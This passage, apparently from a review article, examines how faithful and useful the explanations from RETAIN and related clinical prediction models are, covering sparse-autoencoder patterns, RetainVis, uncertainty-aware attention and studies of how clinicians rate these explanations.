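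Their version, TI-SAE, has 1,280 patterns. Each has a list of weights on a few clinical variables and up to four windows in time. The windows are bell curves:

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If a window is centered at hour 30 ($\mu$) and has a width of 4 hours ($\sigma$), the pattern has a weight of 1 at hour 30, about 0.61 at hour 34 and almost 0 at hour 45. A pattern uses the same variables for all patients, but the windows depend on each patient's record.

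The dictionary shows what the model represents, but not what it uses for a prediction. Yeo and colleagues therefore train a separate selector to choose patterns for each patient. The selector learns to choose patterns so that the prediction stays close to the original when only those patterns remain, and changes when they are removed. The original model stays frozen, so its accuracy doesn't change.

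TI-SAE was more faithful than all the other methods for four of the five models, with scores from 0.043 to 0.097. The selector's training goal closely resembles the removal test, which gives it an advantage over methods that aren't trained for such a test. But this can't fully explain the result, because when Yeo and colleagues trained a selector with the same goal directly on the model's hidden states, it scored only 0.038.

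For STraTS, TI-SAE scored 0.016, no better than raw attention and far below the 0.067 of Integrated Gradients. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to STraTS averaging its internal vectors, which blurs the link between a vector and its variable. A recurrent network like Dipole's would probably be difficult for TI-SAE too, but the five models don't include one.

Removing the restriction to a few variables per pattern lowered TI-SAE's faithfulness score by 58% to 75%, while removing the time windows had little effect on it. The windows mainly help people understand the patterns. A language model names each pattern, and clinicians found most of the names plausible, but a plausible name doesn't prove that the pattern influenced a prediction. The patterns are fairly stable across training runs. When Yeo and colleagues retrained everything, matched patterns shared 77% of their variables.

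### RETAIN as a component of language-model systems

RETAIN is still used, but increasingly for a purpose other than explanation. In *RePrompT*, published in April 2026, RETAIN converts each patient's codes into one vector. Another layer turns this vector into soft prompts, which are learned vectors fed to a language model alongside word embeddings. The language model, a small version of Llama, stays frozen while RETAIN and the added layers are trained. A second set of soft prompts carries information from one visit to the next, much as the hidden state does in a recurrent network.

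The combination predicts better than RETAIN alone. On MIMIC-IV, the AUC rose from 0.670 to 0.706 for readmission and from 0.601 to 0.673 for death. On MIMIC-III, the gains were 0.028 and 0.038. *RASPER*, from October 2026, also turns RETAIN's vector into soft prompts, and it trains a language model to summarize discharge notes, rewarding summaries that improve the prediction.

RETAIN's contributions can't explain the output of such a nonlinear system, but Integrated Gradients could in principle trace a prediction back through the language model and RETAIN to the codes. In *RePrompT*, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, also receives the codes and writes a patient summary that becomes part of the input. A dysrhythmia code can therefore affect the prediction both through RETAIN and through a sentence in the summary. Integrated Gradients can't trace the second route back to the code, because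 a separate model wrote the text. To measure the code's full effect, a developer would have to delete it, generate a new summary and run the system again. Even then, the discharge notes might still mention the irregular heartbeat.

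## What clinicians make of the explanations

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model, without involving doctors. Studies of the people who read explanations can measure whether clinicians agree with an explanation because it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, whether they trust the model more, and whether they make better decisions about patients. One outcome doesn't guarantee another. A doctor might agree that valve disease matters and still ignore the prediction. Another might trust a wrong prediction because its explanation looks sensible, and then make a worse decision than without the model. Most of the studies below looked at agreement, and none compared clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation.

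### RetainVis: exploring and editing contributions

*RetainVis* displays the contributions computed by RetainEX, a variant of RETAIN. RetainEX also receives the gaps between visits and runs its recurrent networks in both directions. It uses one set of code embeddings to compute the attention weights and a second set for the weighted sum. The developers trained it on Korean insurance records to predict a later first diagnosis of heart failure from six months of a patient's visits. Its AUC was 0.954, compared with 0.905 for RETAIN.

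| Level | What the user sees |
| --- | --- |
| Population | a map with one point per patient, where patients with similar contributions lie close together, and a summary of any group the user circles |
| Patient | a line showing the predicted risk after each visit |
| Visit | a row of boxes, from blue for visits that lowered the score to red for visits that raised it |
| Code | a symbol for each code in each visit, placed higher the larger its contribution |

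The tool lets a user add or remove codes and change the dates of visits. It then runs the model again with new attention weights, so it shows what the model would have predicted without a given code, which RETAIN's contributions alone can't show.

Users can also ask for a code to have a larger or smaller contribution. The tool then retrains the model's second set of embeddings for 10 to 20 steps. The attention weights stay the same because they come from the first set. But all patients share the second set, so correcting a code's contribution for one patient changes it for everyone who has that code.

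The published case study follows an invented analyst, Jane, through real records. She finds a patient who developed heart failure although the model had predicted a risk of only 7.6%. The record includes hypertension and aspirin, but also serious injuries, and Jane suspects that the injuries distorted the prediction. She deletes the injuries and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together, and asks for larger contributions from four heart-related entries. The predicted risk rises to 60%. Because she made these changes together, the example can't show whether the injuries caused the low prediction. The retraining was also designed to increase the contributions she selected.

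Medical experts helped design the tool in weekly discussions and proposed the questions it should answer. Two experts also commented on the result. One wanted a "conversation partner" with the simplest possible display, and warned that scores for every code give a doctor more to check and could slow down decisions. The other found some of the charts unintuitive and hard to interpret at first. Both preferred a tool that points to a few places in the record, much like the visit view, and gives detailed reasons only on request. The developers had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses, but they now suggest the full tool for researchers and a simpler one for clinicians.

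These two comments favor showing visits first, but they are opinions, and the developers acknowledge that they have not tested whether the tool helps users solve problems. Showing visits first also carries a risk, because a doctor who opens only the strongly colored boxes would miss visits in which contributions cancel out.

### Agreement with the variables clinicians choose

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, compared a model's choices with those of clinicians. They modified RETAIN so that the network computes a mean and a spread for each attention score and then draws the score at random:

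$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \sigma^2(x)\big), \qquad a = \pi(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the softmax for the weights on time steps and tanh for the weights on embedding dimensions. If a weight is uncertain, it varies widely from one draw to the next, and a chart can show this variation.

Heo and colleagues tested models that predict deaths in intensive care. Clinicians marked the variables they considered meaningful in the records of men and women from their forties to their eighties. The researchers then checked how well the variables each model highlighted matched the clinicians' choices.

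| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RETAIN | 75% | 68% |
| RETAIN with uncertainty-aware attention | 87% | 82% |

Sensitivity is the share of the variables marked by clinicians that the model also highlighted. Specificity is the share of the unmarked variables that the model did not highlight. Suppose a record has 132 variables and the clinicians mark 40 of them. At these rates, RETAIN would highlight 30 of the 40 and 29 others, so about half of its highlights would match. The modified version would highlight 35 of the 40 and 17 others.

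For example, one patient had just been put on a ventilator, and their consciousness score had fallen from 15 to 10. The modified version gave weight to both changes with little uncertainty, while RETAIN emphasized blood pressures that were within the normal range.

The comparison measures only agreement, since Heo and colleagues did not remove the highlighted variables to check whether the output depended on them. The main text also doesn't report how many clinicians took part or how often they agreed with one another. If two clinicians would agree on only 80% of the variables, a model could hardly be expected to agree with them more often.

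Heo and colleagues also let the models withhold a prediction when it was too uncertain. For the same share of correct predictions, the modified version made fewer wrong ones than RETAIN. This could help doctors decide when to ignore the model, but no doctors took part in the test.

### RETAIN in applied studies

Applied studies often present RETAIN's explanations as a reason to use the model, but check them less carefully than its accuracy.

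#### Preterm birth

*PredictPTB* (AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel, 2022) predicted preterm birth from the records of 222,436 US deliveries. Its model drops RETAIN's visit weight $\alpha$ and keeps only $\beta$, which removes the identifiability problem between the two. The model had an AUC of 0.822 when predicting one month before delivery from records of the pregnancy, compared with 0.795 for RETAIN.

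The contributions used to explain a prediction don't generally add up to its logit, because the formula for them leaves out the nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that the model applies to each visit's embedding.

AlSaad and colleagues evaluated the explanations by comparing individual patients' charts with the medical literature. For one woman, the model highlighted a visit two years earlier, when she had given birth early because of severe preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A previous early birth and preeclampsia are both known risk factors, so the explanation is plausible.

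For another woman, the two models highlighted different parts of the same record.

| Model | Visits highlighted | Codes in those visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PredictPTB | February 2016, about a month before delivery | anxiety, throat and respiratory infection, throat culture |
| RETAIN | August 2013 to December 2014 | positive pregnancy test, contraception advice, vaginal infection |

AlSaad and colleagues consider the first explanation more clinically relevant, since studies have linked anxiety and respiratory infections to preterm birth. But the two charts explain different models. RETAIN may have relied on the older visits, in which case its chart correctly shows a weakness in the model. Deleting the highlighted visits and rerunning both models would have tested this. The researchers also didn't ask clinicians to rate the charts. All three had earlier worked on the asthma study that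 tested explanations by planting an invented code in children's records, but they report no such test here.

#### Length of stay after surgery

Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives and the Reverse Time Attention*, used RETAIN to predict which patients would stay in hospital for at least ten days after ovarian cancer surgery. The input was nursing records from the first three days, written in standard phrases such as "checked the vital signs", each with its own code. Han and colleagues developed the model on 320 patients and tested it on 34 later ones.

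They also asked a gynecologic oncologist with 15 years of experience to use the medical notes to make the same prediction for the 34 patients. The model's AUC was 0.81 and the physician's was 0.58. The published rates imply the following numbers of patients.

| | Long stays correctly predicted | Short stays wrongly predicted to be long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RETAIN | 4 of 9 | 0 of 25 |
| Physician | 4 of 9 | 7 of 25 |

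The model found no more of the long stays than the physician did, but it raised no false alarms. The AUCs exaggerate the difference. The physician's AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it does for yes-or-no answers. The model's AUC also reflects how well it ranked patients by a graded score. If the model had given only yes-or-no answers, its AUC would have been 0.72. Their inputs also differed, since the physician read medical notes and the model received nursing entries. The physician never saw the model's predictions or explanations, so the result doesn't show whether either would improve a doctor's judgment.

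To find influential entries, Han and colleagues tested whether each entry's contributions differed between patients with long and short stays. They list 13 entries, led by "confirmed by a doctor", pain relief through a drip, and intravenous fluids. In the 34 later patients, nine of the 13 still differed significantly. Because the contributions add up to the model's score, some must differ between the two groups if the model separates them. The test shows which entries separate the groups within the model, but not whether the predictions would change without those entries.

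A separate look at the records showed that nurses first recorded fluids and pain relief a few hours later for patients with long stays. Han and colleagues conclude that a long stay is more likely when these treatments come late. The delay may be a useful warning sign, but giving fluids earlier wouldn't necessarily shorten the stay, because sicker patients may have had longer operations or a slower recovery.

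### Four clinicians rate explanations from sparse autoencoders

In 2026, Yeo and colleagues asked four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, to judge the results of their method. The method describes a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few clinical patterns.

The clinicians first rated 30 pattern names written by a language model, such as "acute kidney injury with oliguria" (low urine output), on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. A common objection was that a name was too specific. For example, one pattern was named "cardiogenic shock", but its variables couldn't distinguish this from other kinds of shock.

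The clinicians then compared two written explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote both, one from the patterns and the other from the measurements with the highest Integrated Gradients scores. The table shows the majority votes.

| Question | Patterns better | Integrated Gradients better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which text better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
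| Which would be more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which more faithfully reports the analysis behind it? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

In the third question, "faithful" means only that the text matches the scores or patterns given to the language model, which is a narrower sense than in the rest of this literature. The question doesn't cover whether those scores or patterns reflect what the prediction model used, which clinicians couldn't judge by reading.

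The clinicians often disagreed with each other. On the third question, one called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none a tie. On the first question, when two clinicians both chose a side, they chose the same one 68% of the time. They would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, since all four usually preferred the pattern-based texts. The votes therefore support a general preference for those texts but are a poor guide to which explanation is better for a particular patient.

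The preference may also depend more on the names than on the patterns. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names and their descriptions, a language model acting as judge preferred the pattern-based text in 24 cases and the other text in 23, compared with 33 and 15 before the removal. They warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

### Trust and decisions

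More trust in a model is useful only if the model is accurate enough to justify it. If a model is right for 80 of 100 patients and an explanation convinces a doctor that it is right for all 100, the doctor trusts the model more but can no longer identify the 20 errors.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured how well people could predict whether a model would be right or wrong. They randomly divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool into nine groups and showed them a network's classifications of bird photographs. Eight groups also received explanations, each from a different method. The five groups whose explanations highlighted parts of the image did no better than the group without explanations. Two of the other groups did significantly better. One received explanations based on concepts such as stripes, and the other was shown what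 change to the image would have changed the network's answer.

This is weak evidence about attention in health records, because the participants weren't clinicians and the five highlighting methods included LIME and gradient scores but not the attention weights of a recurrent network. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that highlighting the important parts of a record is enough to help a doctor recognize wrong predictions. Editing a record in *RetainVis* resembles the method that shows what would have changed the answer, so it may be more worth testing.

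| Study | Agreement | Trust | Decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *RetainVis* | informal comments from two experts | not measured | not measured |
| Heo and colleagues | match with clinicians' variables | not measured | not measured |
| AlSaad and colleagues | researchers' own comparison with the literature | not measured | not measured |
| Han and colleagues | not measured | not measured | one physician's predictions, without the model |
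| Yeo and colleagues | ratings and preferences of four clinicians | not measured | opinions on usefulness only |
| Akula and Zhu | satisfaction of non-clinicians | measured, with bird photographs | not measured |

None of these studies tested whether the same users do better with visit scores or with code scores. A suitable experiment would give doctors predictions for comparable patients with no explanation, with visit totals, or with code contributions from the same model. Some predictions would have to be wrong for a known reason, such as reliance on the skin disorder code. Researchers could then measure how often doctors accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, and how long they take.

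### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

The main argument against relying on clinicians' agreement is that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can mislead them. For example, a chart might highlight a dysrhythmia when a skin disorder drove the prediction. Developers could make this problem worse by choosing the explanation method that clinicians like best.

An automatic comparison by Yeo and colleagues shows that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. They measured plausibility by how often a method ranked readings that indicate organ failure above other readings, where random scores would reach about 0.50. For their pretrained transformer, WinIT, a removal-based method, reached 0.611 and Integrated Gradients 0.549. WinIT scored lower on the faithfulness test, with 0.030 against 0.051. It was more plausible but less faithful than Integrated Gradients for four of the five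 models.

An imperfect explanation can still reveal errors. The high weight on nitroglycerin in Kaji and colleagues' heart-attack model pointed to a problem worth investigating, although nobody had shown that the weights reflected how the model made its predictions.

This reply is stronger for researchers than for doctors. Suppose the skin disorder drives 100 predictions and the charts show this in only 20 of them. A researcher who looks through all 100 charts will probably notice the fault. A doctor with one of these patients has an 80% chance of seeing a chart that looks fine. Either could delete the skin disorder code and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes, but a doctor who sees a plausible chart has little reason to try. Developers could have the software run such checks and show the results next to the explanation.
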